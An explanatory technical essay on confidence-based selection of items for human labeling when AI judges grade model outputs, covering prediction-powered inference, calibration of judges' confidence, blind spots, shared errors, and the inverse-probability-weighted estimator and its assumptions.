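# When an AI judge's confidence misdirects human labeling

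## How an AI judge's confidence decides what people label

An AI judge is a language model that grades another AI system's outputs, for example on whether an answer is correct or whether an agent behaved safely. Developers use judges because people are slow and expensive. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) puts the cost of reviewing one agent transcript in medicine, law and finance at several dollars for an expert and cents for a judge. But judges make mistakes, so an evaluator who wants a reliable estimate still needs some human grades. Confidence-based labeling is a way to choose which outputs people grade. The judge reports a confidence with each grade, and outputs with lower confidence are more likely to go to a person. How well this works depends on whether the judge is less confident in the grades it gets wrong.

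### A pass rate from 500 labels

Suppose a developer wants to know a new model's pass rate, the share of its answers that are correct, on 10,000 questions. A judge grades every answer. Each grade is a judge verdict, written f, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer can also pay people to grade answers, but the budget covers only 500. A human label, Y, counts as the correct grade for its answer. (People err and disagree too, but the method takes their labels as the truth.)

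The easiest estimate is the average of the judge's verdicts, but it can be badly off. Martinon and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 agent transcripts that experts had already marked as safe or risky. The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of them, and the judge in about 65.5%. More verdicts would not have corrected the error, because they would only have measured the judge's inflated rate more precisely.

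One safe alternative is to ignore the judge, pick 500 answers at random and average their human labels. This estimate is right on average but uses none of the judge's verdicts. If the true pass rate is 70%, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is about 2 percentage points.

A better baseline is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. It averages the judge's verdicts on all the answers and uses the human labels only to measure how far off the judge is. Say the judge passes 78% of the 10,000 answers. Among 500 answers picked at random, it passes 395 and people pass 355. The judge's pass rate on those 500 is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70%.

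This works however bad the judge is, because a random sample reveals the judge's average error. A worse judge makes the estimate less precise, since the noise now comes mostly from how often the judge and people disagree. If the judge is wrong on 10% of answers, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Researchers usually express such a gain as an effective sample size, which is the number of labels a stated baseline would need to reach the same precision. The 500 labels here have an effective sample size of roughly 1,000 when the baseline is human labels alone.

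In both baselines, every answer has the same labeling probability, π, which is its chance of being labeled by a person (500 in 10,000, or 5%). From here on, uniform labeling means giving every answer the same π while still using the judge's verdicts, as prediction-powered inference does. Confidence-based labeling also uses the verdicts and the correction, but it sets each answer's π according to the judge's confidence.

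### Where the confidence comes from

A judge's confidence, C, is its probability that its own verdict is right. There are two main ways to get one.

The first way to measure an AI judge's confidence is to use the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible token before choosing each one. If the judge has to answer with a single letter, the probabilities of the allowed letters, rescaled to sum to one, show how strongly it favors each answer. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* with Llama 3.1 405B on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D.

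Commercial providers often withhold token probabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never supplied them, OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and Google gives them only for the 20 most likely tokens. In practice, availability varies by model and settings. An error message posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* attributes the refusal to the use of a reasoning model, and in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer gets the probabilities after switching reasoning off. A developer on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

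The other way is to ask the judge how confident it is. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used two prompts. To grade politeness, they first showed GPT-4o a text and asked for one letter, A for polite or B for impolite. The second prompt repeated the text and GPT-4o's answer, then asked how likely the text was to be polite (or impolite), with the reply limited to a number between 0 and 1. For a pass rate, the first prompt would ask for pass or fail and the second for the probability that this verdict is right. Martinon and colleagues asked for a verdict and a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 10, in the same reply.

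The two-step prompt goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which found that the confidence models stated was typically closer to their actual accuracy than their answer probabilities, estimated by sampling each question ten times. The paper's evidence for asking in two steps is weaker. With GPT-3.5 and a single guess per question, a separate second prompt gave worse confidence scores than asking for everything together on all three question sets. The models date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for a current judge.

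Here, "closer to the truth" refers to calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the observed share of its verdicts that are correct. If a judge reports a confidence of 0.9 on 2,000 answers and about 1,800 of those verdicts match the human label, it is calibrated at that level. If only 1,500 match, it is overconfident, and its error rate at that level is 25%, not the 10% implied by its confidence.

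Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful for choosing which answers to label. A judge that is right on 90% of answers and reports 0.9 on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to check one answer before another. Tian and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that guesses at random between two answers and always reports 50%. Miscalibration does harm when it overstates the chance of error on some answers relative to others, but some miscalibration is harmless. If a judge's true error rate were exactly double what it reported on every answer, the ranking and proportions of the reported error rates would still be right, and the choice of what to label would be the same.

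### From confidence to labels

The procedure starts with the judge grading all 10,000 answers and reporting a confidence for each. No person has graded anything yet.

Next, the evaluator turns each confidence into a labeling probability. Define the stated uncertainty, u, as one minus the confidence. In the simplest rule, which Zrnic and Candès (2024) set out in *Active Statistical Inference*, π is proportional to u, scaled so that the expected number of labels meets the budget:

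π = (500 / 10,000) × u / (average u)

Suppose the average stated uncertainty is 0.10 and uniform labeling would give every answer a 5% chance of being labeled. An answer graded with confidence 0.60 has u = 0.40, four times the average, so its labeling probability is four times 5%, or 20%. An answer graded with confidence 0.99 has u = 0.01 and a labeling probability of 0.5%. The rule uses u as a guess at the size of the judge's error, because labels are most useful where the error is large. As labels come in, Gligorić and colleagues fit a model that predicts the judge's error from its confidence, and they set π from that prediction rather than directly from u.

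A separate random draw then sends each answer to a person with probability π. Because the draws are independent, the number of labels varies around an average of 500; a run might produce 480 or 520.

Reweighting can correct for labeling confident answers less often, as long as answers are chosen at random and each has some chance of being labeled, even 0.5%. If people instead grade only the 500 answers with the lowest confidence, the labels contain no information about the judge's mistakes on the rest, and reweighting can't recover it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes this strategy in its comparison under the name low confidence sampling.

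Last, as in prediction-powered inference, the evaluator averages all the judge's verdicts and shifts that average by the error estimated from the human labels. But the labeled answers aren't a fair sample, because answers on which the judge had low confidence were more likely to be drawn. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each labeled answer by 1 divided by its chance of being drawn, so an answer with a 20% chance counts as 5 answers and one with a 0.5% chance counts as 200. In a set of 10,000 answers, the estimated pass rate drops by 0.05 percentage points if people overturn a pass on the first answer, but by 2 points if they overturn a pass on the second.

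### Why anyone would prefer this to uniform labeling

Zrnic and Candès developed active inference without AI judges in mind, drawing on survey sampling and on active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model helps pick its own training examples. They pointed out that prediction-powered inference is the special case in which every labeling probability is equal. One of their tests used a Pew survey on whether Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from background facts such as age, education and party, and its uncertainty determined that person's labeling probability. For the same precision, the method needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform labeling and over 70% fewer than using human labels alone. The model had been trained on the other half of the same survey, so its uncertainty had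 a good chance of being accurate, whereas a general-purpose language model grading answers to a new prompt has had no such training.

Gligorić and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using stated confidence instead of class probabilities. Two of their five tasks estimate plain averages, the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning articles among 2,000 news texts. With 500 human labels, their method raised the effective sample size, compared with human labels alone, by 30% for left-leaning articles and 64% for right-leaning ones. Uniform labeling raised it by 21% and 61%. These differences are small compared with the spread between trials, and they don't come entirely from the choice of which texts to label, because the confidence-based version also tuned how heavily it relied on the model's verdicts and the uniform version did not.

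The 2026 test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 points the same way. Martinon and colleagues gave each method 100 expert labels and measured the effective sample size against human labels alone:

| How the labels were chosen | 100 labels were worth about |
|---|---|
| Uniform labeling | 143 |
| Confidence-based labeling | 148 |
| By application domain (finance, web and so on), ignoring confidence | 157 |

Most of the gain came from using the judge's verdicts. Adding its confidence helped about as much as five more labels would have, less than knowing each transcript's domain did.

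In theory, the case for confidence-based labeling is strongest when the evaluated model is as good as the judge, because the judge can then help uniform labeling only up to a limit. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, no unbiased estimate built on uniformly drawn labels can more than double the effective sample size compared with using human labels alone. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels, however many verdicts it produces. This is because its mistakes are at least as numerous as the model's failures, which makes a "fail" verdict a poor guide to where the failures are. The limit doesn't apply in the running example, where the judge is right on 90% of answers from a model that passes 70%. It would apply if the model passed 92% and the judge were still right on 90%.

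Dorner and colleagues note that their result covers uniform sampling and not cleverer schemes, so using the judge's confidence to choose which answers to label might do better. The judge in the earlier example is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 answers. If all 1,000 errors fell among 2,000 answers on which it reported a confidence of 0.5, and it reported near-certainty on the rest, nearly all of the labeling budget would go to those 2,000 answers, each with a labeling probability of about 25%. The standard error would drop from 1.4 points to about 0.7 with the same 500 labels. A real judge is unlikely to separate its errors that cleanly, especially on hard answers from a model stronger than itself, and judges are often overconfident. But even part of that gain would be useful when uniform labeling can offer so little further improvement.

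Problems arise when the judge reports high confidence but is wrong. People label few of these confident errors, and each one they do label gets a very large weight in the correction. The estimate stays right on average, but it can be noisier than one from uniform labeling on the same budget. Zrnic and Candès warned of this, and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) repeats the warning.

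## Where judges' confidence departs from their errors

A judge's confidence can misdirect labeling by being too high on every answer, by being no lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, or by being reliable on most answers but not on one kind.

Overconfidence is harmless if the judge understates every error rate by the same factor, but it can misdirect labeling if the judge overstates its confidence by the same number of points on every answer. Suppose a judge is 10 points too confident, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.90 and 89% of the time when it reports 0.99. Its stated uncertainties are 0.10 and 0.01, so an answer graded at 0.90 gets ten times the labeling probability of one graded at 0.99. The judge's actual error rates are 20% and 11%, which differ by less than a factor of two.

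The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of whether a judge is less confident in its wrong verdicts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence distinguishes them no better than a coin flip. Below 0.5, the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

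The judge's most important fault here is a blind spot, a kind of item on which it makes many errors but reports high confidence. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers in the running example are long proofs. The judge reports 0.99 confidence on every proof but is wrong on 200 of them. With an average stated uncertainty of 0.10, each proof has a 0.5% probability of being labeled, so people can expect to label five proofs, including only one of the 200 errors. The label on that error gets a weight of 200.

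A blind spot of this size barely changes summary statistics. The most common one, expected calibration error, groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The proofs would add at most 2 percentage points to it.

### How far judges overstate their accuracy

Tian, Han and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, first appeared in 2025). Each of the benchmark's 350 items pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one, and the judge has to pick the better response. The items cover knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. The researchers measured confidence in three ways. First, the judge gave a number from 0 to 100 with its verdict. Second, it judged each pair ten times, and the share of runs that agreed with the majority counted as its confidence.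 Third, for eight models, they used the token probabilities of the two options. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for six of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Stated | Ten repeated runs | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
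| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |

More accurate judges were better calibrated. Repeating the question worsened calibration for most judges, probably because a model that gives the same wrong verdict ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

The figures for the weakest judges are probably too high. Random guessing would pick the right response half the time, so an accuracy of 27% suggests that the scoring penalized something besides wrong picks, such as inconsistent verdicts. Li, Miao and colleagues (*JEV-as-a-Judge*, 2026) later measured 72% accuracy for GPT-4.1 on JudgeBench, 9 points higher than in the table.

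Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, also found that stronger judges gave better probabilities. They asked 13 models to state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains from grade-school math to summarization. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. Eight small open models averaged 0.41 and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.30, both worse than that baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23. It was the only frontier model in the test, and each domain had just 40 answers, so the trend is suggestive at most.

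Judges from 2026 still report high confidence on nearly everything. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle real requests to scientific agents, used three judges, whose average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 (Qwen3.8 Max) to 0.92 (GPT-5.6 Sol). They reported confidence below 0.7 on only 1.5% of their roughly 4,800 assessments. This doesn't prove overconfidence, since the judges might be right that often. They also tended to be more confident when they gave a low score, so a labeling process that sends people the least confident grades would have them check more high scores than low ones.

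### Whether confidence drops when the verdict is wrong

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found almost no drop in confidence when judges were wrong. They had four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judge how well passages answered search queries, and measured confidence as the token probability of each verdict. On the 2019 queries, Gemma-3-4B's confidence averaged 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it wrongly did so.

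The models also chose the better of two passages, and on this task their confidence differed a little more between right and wrong choices. Qwen-3-8B's average confidence was 0.974 on right choices and 0.946 on wrong ones. The labeling rule uses stated uncertainty, which rose from 0.026 on right choices to 0.054 on wrong ones, so Qwen's wrong choices would be about twice as likely to be labeled. For Llama-3.2-3B, stated uncertainty rose only from 0.019 to 0.022, so confidence-based labeling would hardly favor its errors.

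Those averages leave out the worst cases. Yu and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders. On 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the year of the queries, the model changed its choice when the order changed, so one of its two choices had to be wrong. Yet its confidence was above 0.95 both times on about 75% of these pairs.

Larger and newer judges differ widely in how confident they are in verdicts that they reverse when the order of a pair changes. Li and colleagues tested 14 language models, two reward models, and JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each allowed label but writes no text. The language models had to state their probabilities. GPT-6 Astra reversed 23 verdicts, and its confidence had been below 0.9 on all of them. JEV reversed 95, and its confidence had been 0.9 or higher on only three. But 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's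 reversals and 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's came at a confidence of 0.9 or higher.

The judges' errors show the same split. The next table covers RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary comparisons between responses, and the harder JudgeBench. A "confident" error is one where the judge's confidence was at least 0.9.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | Share of errors that were confident | JudgeBench accuracy | Share of errors that were confident |
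|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5% | 21% | 78.6% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 41% | 93.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 53% | 87.4% | 68% |

On JudgeBench, Gemini made 44 errors and JEV made 75, but about 30 of Gemini's errors were confident, compared with nine of JEV's. A more accurate judge can therefore be a worse guide to which items people should label. Averaging Gemini's probabilities over both orders of each pair is an easy partial fix. When Li and colleagues did this, Gemini's AUROC on pairs from the two benchmarks rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

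Even when a judge's confidence score is informative, human labelers can miss some of its errors. JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 of 4,850 items, and about 2% of those verdicts disagreed with the benchmark's label. Some of the labels are wrong, so these disagreements may not all be JEV's errors. Still, under the simplest rule, an item with zero stated uncertainty has zero probability of being labeled, so people would never see any of the 2,332 items.

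### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Early research favored token probabilities as a measure of confidence. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), they are well calibrated when a model answers multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, a finding that goes back to 2022. Work from 2023 and 2024 suggests that preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward replies that people rate highly, can make token probabilities overconfident. Gligorić and colleagues cite this work as their reason for asking GPT-4o to state its confidence.

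The 2025 JudgeBench results mostly support that choice. Stated confidence was better calibrated for six of the eight models for which Tian, Han and colleagues had both measures; DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two exceptions. But this doesn't settle which measure is better for a new judge. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure looks better can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

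Reasoning before the verdict causes a separate problem for token probabilities. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims and summaries against source texts, writing an analysis and then a verdict in a structured format. On three public datasets, at least 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, probably because the analysis had already settled the verdict. If so, the token probability reflects how well the verdict follows from the analysis, and it can be high even when the analysis is wrong.

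The AUROC of these probabilities was 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51 on the three datasets. For three Qwen3.5 models it ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so their confidence was, if anything, higher when they were wrong.

Confidence-based labeling does not become uniform even when a judge's stated probabilities are all at least 0.999. The rule scales stated uncertainty to fit the budget, so an answer at 0.999 is ten times as likely to be labeled as one at 0.9999. If such differences are unrelated to errors, labeling probabilities will vary widely for no good reason.

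Token probabilities did better on the criteria that Indeed, Qi and colleagues' company, uses to grade its own AI-written text. With GPT-4.1-mini again as the judge, they separated right from wrong verdicts better than stated confidence did on three of the four criteria that had both measures. On whether an attribution was accurate, for example, the AUROC was 0.72 for token probabilities and 0.63 for stated confidence. Stated confidence did better on whether a text promised too much, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.60.

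Qi and colleagues propose a different signal, computed from the analysis itself. They check whether the steps agree with the verdict and whether the quotations occur in the source, then combine these checks into one score using a small statistical model fitted to labeled examples. On the public datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91.

Providers of the strongest current judges often withhold token probabilities, so users can't choose between those and the judge's stated confidence. Stated confidence can still work well. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra reasoned briefly before each verdict, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, a set of factual answers to check against supplied evidence.

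### The same judge on different kinds of item

Even older models' stated confidence was informative in some annotation tasks. Gligorić and colleagues had GPT-4o label the politeness of online requests, the stance of news headlines on global warming and the political leaning of news articles. In all three tasks, its verdicts matched the human labels more often when its confidence was higher, although its overall agreement with people was only moderate. This pattern partly explains why confidence-based labeling did well in their tests.

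GPT-4o's stated confidence was also off by 39 points on JudgeBench. The two studies used different prompts, and Gligorić and colleagues asked for the confidence in a separate step, so the comparison isn't controlled. But the tasks differ far more than the prompts do. A reader can usually tell from its wording whether a request is polite, but a judge may have to work through a proof or trace a program to find the subtle mistake in a JudgeBench response. An evaluator who had validated GPT-4o's confidence on the annotation tasks would have had no warning of the error on JudgeBench.

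Li and colleagues found an equally sharp contrast for newer judges. They tested the judges, without any reference text, on 200 general chatbot responses that people had labeled for hallucinations. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56% of the human labels, little better than chance, while its confidence averaged 0.96. JEV agreed with 53.5% at an average confidence of 0.91. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on these responses, compared with 0.83 on the HaluEval answers that came with evidence.

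If answers with and without evidence were combined in one pass rate, the judge's worst verdicts would be among those people are least likely to check. The sample of answers without evidence is small, and its labels come from a different source than those for the answers with evidence, so missing evidence may not explain the whole difference.

### Hard items and stronger models

Because of the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for uniform labeling, confidence-based labeling can help most when the evaluated model is as good as the judge. That benefit would be at risk if judges were also most often confidently wrong in this situation. This would require the judge to make more errors on hard items or on stronger models' answers while staying confident.

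Judges make more errors on hard items. Li and colleagues measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other language models judged it wrongly. On items that all 13 judged correctly, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were each right more than 99% of the time. On items that at least ten judged wrongly, both were right less than 10% of the time, although many of those items have questionable labels.

The nearest comparison for confidence is between RewardBench and JudgeBench. JEV's confidence dropped on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, but not by enough. It reported confidence of at least 0.9 on 77% of RewardBench pairs and 39% of JudgeBench pairs, but the error rate among these high-confidence verdicts rose from 2.1% to 6.5%. The AUROC of its confidence also fell, from 0.88 to 0.75.

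GPT-6 Astra, the much better judge on JudgeBench, showed no such pattern. Its error rate at confidence of 0.9 or above was 3.5% on RewardBench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. This suggests that the pattern depends on how hard an item is for the particular judge. However, the counts are small, and JEV's 6.5% error rate comes from nine errors in 138 verdicts.

The evidence on stronger models covers only errors, not confidence. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check answers from 15 models. To compare wrong answers fairly, it used only problems that every answering model had gotten wrong at least once. Checkers were worse at catching wrong answers from more capable models. Weaker models made more surface-level mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, which are easy to spot.

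Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a related effect on three coding benchmarks, where wrong answers from more capable models passed automatic checks more often. But for checkers that give a score, Iyengar traced the rise to using the same passing score for every model. This suggests that stronger models' answers generally get higher scores, and that the scores may still separate one model's right answers from its wrong ones. If judges' confidence behaves the same way, judges would be more overconfident about a stronger model's answers but no worse at telling which ones are wrong.

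The evidence for the full claim is therefore indirect. Li and colleagues measured both confidence and errors, but they compared benchmarks and did not vary the ability of the model that wrote the answers. The other two studies varied which model wrote the answers and measured the judge's errors but not its confidence. A direct test would give one judge several models' answers to the same questions, then plot the judge's confidence and error rate against each model's ability.

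### Why a judge would be sure and wrong

Judges make errors on items they can't solve themselves, and this is one proposed cause of the mismatch between their confidence and their errors. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 Astra when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, such as whether a reply refused a harmful request, but it fell 14 points behind on math and 28 points behind on logic puzzles. However, 88% of JEV's errors on JudgeBench had a confidence below 0.9, so its lack of ability mostly produced doubtful verdicts, which people would be likely to check.

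A judge may also be able to check an answer that it couldn't have written. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard math problems, one step at a time. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same share on both measures, so the difference shows only that the models caught at least some of their own mistakes.

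Fluent writing is a better-supported cause of confident errors. RM-Bench, another set of paired answers, comes close to an experiment on this because it keeps the content of each answer fixed and varies only how elaborately it is written. When the correct answer was the more elaborate one, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 7.9% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.76 between the two cases.

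Yu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their small models, which tended to rate poor passages as more relevant after a rewrite that lengthened them without changing their meaning. GPT-6 Astra was much harder to mislead, and its accuracy on RM-Bench fell only from 91.8% when both answers had the same style to 90.1% when the wrong one was more elaborate. Evaluated models that write well and make few obvious mistakes could mislead weaker judges in the same way, though RM-Bench doesn't test that.

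The last proposed cause is that the judge would have made the same mistake as the model it is grading, and so has little reason to doubt the answer. Most of the evidence, though, concerns mistakes that judges share with one another. The most informative test, run in September 2026, comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). JEV and three low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and checked how the three language models had graded those items.

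Of the 252 grades, 242 (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched, after accounting for how often each model gives that wrong grade on similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated JEV's wrong answer 95% of the time. The low-priced models repeated 87% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of JEV's type, compared with an expected 48%.

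Some of these errors may be disputes over the right label. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. An evaluator who takes the human label as the truth has to correct for both disputes and mistakes, but a dispute is weaker evidence of a flaw in the judges. Rao and Callison-Burch also didn't ask the language models for their confidence, so they showed that the models shared JEV's errors but not that the models were equally confident.

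Other results point to shared errors. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition math problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that a panel of nine judges was worth about two independent ones, and tests for shared errors beyond those that item difficulty would explain. On the 2,332 items where JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1, GPT-6 Astra and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two.

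That last figure means that an evaluator who used GPT-6 Astra to check JEV's most confident verdicts would have found almost none of the errors, even though GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much per verdict as JEV in Li and colleagues' tests. To find those errors, people have to label some of the answers the judge is sure about.

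## Inverse-probability weights and when the estimate is unbiased

The corrected estimate, with its weights of 1/π, fits in one formula, which Zrnic and Candès give. Write ξ for the result of an item's random draw: 1 if a person labels the item and 0 if nobody does. Then

estimate = average over all items of [ f + (Y − f) × ξ / π ]

Every item contributes the judge's verdict, f, to the estimate. A labeled item also contributes the correction Y − f, multiplied by 1/π. Statisticians call this formula augmented inverse propensity weighting and were using it for missing data in the 1990s.

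### The proof, and one item worked through

For a given set of items, f, Y and π are fixed numbers. Only ξ varies from run to run, and it equals 1 with probability π. Writing E for the average over all possible draws:

E[ ξ / π ] = π / π = 1

E[ f + (Y − f) × ξ / π ] = f + (Y − f) = Y

E[ estimate ] = average of Y = the true mean

This derivation doesn't use the judge's accuracy or calibration, so the estimate would be right on average even if the judge marked every answer as failing or picked its confidence scores at random. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for regressions on AI-labeled documents, no matter how biased the AI labels are. They also showed that accurate labels still need correcting. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, an uncorrected analysis produced 95% confidence intervals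 that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

One of the long proofs that the judge gets wrong with high confidence shows the cancellation in a single item. The judge passes the proof (f = 1), a person would fail it (Y = 0), and the judge's confidence of 0.99 gives a labeling probability of 0.5%. In 199 runs out of 200, nobody labels the proof and it contributes 1 instead of 0. In the remaining run, someone labels it and it contributes 1 + (0 − 1) × 200 = −199. The average over the 200 runs is (199 × 1 − 199) / 200 = 0, the correct value.

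With a confidence of 0.60 and a labeling probability of 20%, the same proof would contribute 1 in 80% of runs and −4 in the other 20%, which also averages to 0. The judge's overconfidence makes the correction rarer and larger but does not change its average.

### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that items are chosen for labeling at random, and that π is each item's actual probability of being chosen. Every π must be above zero and fixed before anyone sees the item's label. The proof also assumes that the human labels are correct.

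If π is zero, ξ is always 0 and the judge's verdict stands in every run, as it would for the 2,332 items on which JEV reported full confidence. Rounding alone may cause this, because JEV's probabilities are rounded. About 51 of the 2,332 verdicts were wrong by the benchmark's labels. If all 4,850 items in the test by Li and colleagues belonged to one pass-rate evaluation and the 51 errors were all wrong passes, the estimate would be about 1 percentage point too high on average, whatever the labeling budget.

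Zrnic and Candès note that π = 0 would be ideal for an item the judge gets right, since there is nothing to correct, but the judge can be fully confident and still wrong.

Reusing old labels has the same problem. Human labels for last month's model's answers can't guarantee an unbiased correction of the judge's verdicts on this month's model, because none of the new answers could have been sampled. Egami and colleagues exclude such cases from their result.

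The weight also has to match the item's actual chance of being labeled. Suppose that in the running example the judge wrongly passes 900 answers and wrongly fails 100, so its pass rate is 78% when the true rate is 70%. Under uniform labeling at 5%, people should receive about 45 of the wrong passes. But reviewers may skip half of them, say because the mistakes are deep in long answers. A wrong pass then has a 2.5% chance of being labeled, but its weight is still 20. On average the correction removes 450 wrong passes instead of 900, and the estimate is 74.5% instead of 70%.

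An evaluator can still use earlier labels to adjust the labeling probabilities of later items, as long as each item's π is fixed before the draw that decides whether to label it. Zrnic and Candès have a sequential version that works this way.

The value of f must also not depend on the item's own label. Egami and colleagues compute f with a model trained to predict the human label from the AI label, rather than using the raw AI label. A model trained on an item's own label could hide the error that the label should reveal, so they split the documents into groups and predict each group with a model trained on the others. An evaluator who saw a wrong verdict with a weight of 200, decided that the sample was unlucky, and drew a new one would break the condition.

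### When the human label is wrong

The estimate averages to the mean of Y, so any bias in the human labels biases the estimate by the same amount. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) makes this point about such corrections in general. Even random errors can bias the estimate. If reviewers mislabel 5% of answers regardless of quality and the true pass rate is 70%, their labels average 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68%.

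Labels can also be less accurate than the judge's verdicts on the items where the two disagree. Li and colleagues had a person check 26 HaluEval answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the benchmark's label, without showing the person the label or the verdicts. The person's final decisions agreed with the judges on 24. An evaluator who treated the benchmark's labels as the truth would have introduced errors by correcting the judges on those 24 answers.

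Chew and Williams address this by applying the weighting twice. People label a random sample of the items, and an expert then rules on a random part of that sample. The expert's rulings correct the ordinary human labels, which then correct the automated ones. The expert can check a larger share of the items on which two reviewers disagree, but must also check some on which they agree, because both reviewers can be wrong. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, the typical error of the estimate was 10–17% lower than with the expert's rulings alone, provided the ordinary labels were informative. The estimate is still unbiased only relative to what the expert would have said, which may be the best available standard of correctness on subjective questions.

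### Accepting confident verdicts at a fixed cutoff

Many systems accept every verdict with confidence above a fixed cutoff and send the rest for review, with no random draw. Labeling only the 500 answers with the lowest judge confidence also involves no random draw.

Suppose people label every item below the cutoff. The estimate is then the average of f over the accepted items and Y over the others. Subtracting the true mean leaves only the accepted items:

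bias = (accepted items wrongly passed − accepted items wrongly failed) / (all items)

This is the net confident error. It is the same in every run, and handling the items below the cutoff more carefully does not reduce it. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.9 would keep the judge's verdicts on all 1,000 long proofs. If the judge's 200 errors there are all wrong passes, they alone raise the estimate by 2 points.

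A confidence cutoff can still give an accurate average with a poor judge if the judge's confident wrong passes and wrong fails happen to cancel out. The average is least accurate when the confident errors are mostly wrong passes or mostly wrong fails.

JEV's errors on HaluEval are mostly wrong passes. Of 3,000 answers, half of them hallucinated, JEV wrongly passed about 300 and wrongly failed about 84, so its raw pass rate was about 57% when the benchmark's was 50%. Li and colleagues' system accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence is high, at a cutoff of 0.9 in their main analysis, and escalates the rest. At that cutoff, the system would accept 2,491 of the verdicts, 171 of which were wrong. If wrong passes made up the same share of those 171 as of JEV's errors overall, and people labeled the other 509 answers, the estimated pass rate would be about 3 points too high. If people instead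 labeled about 509 randomly chosen answers, and those labels were used to correct JEV's raw pass rate, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points and no bias.

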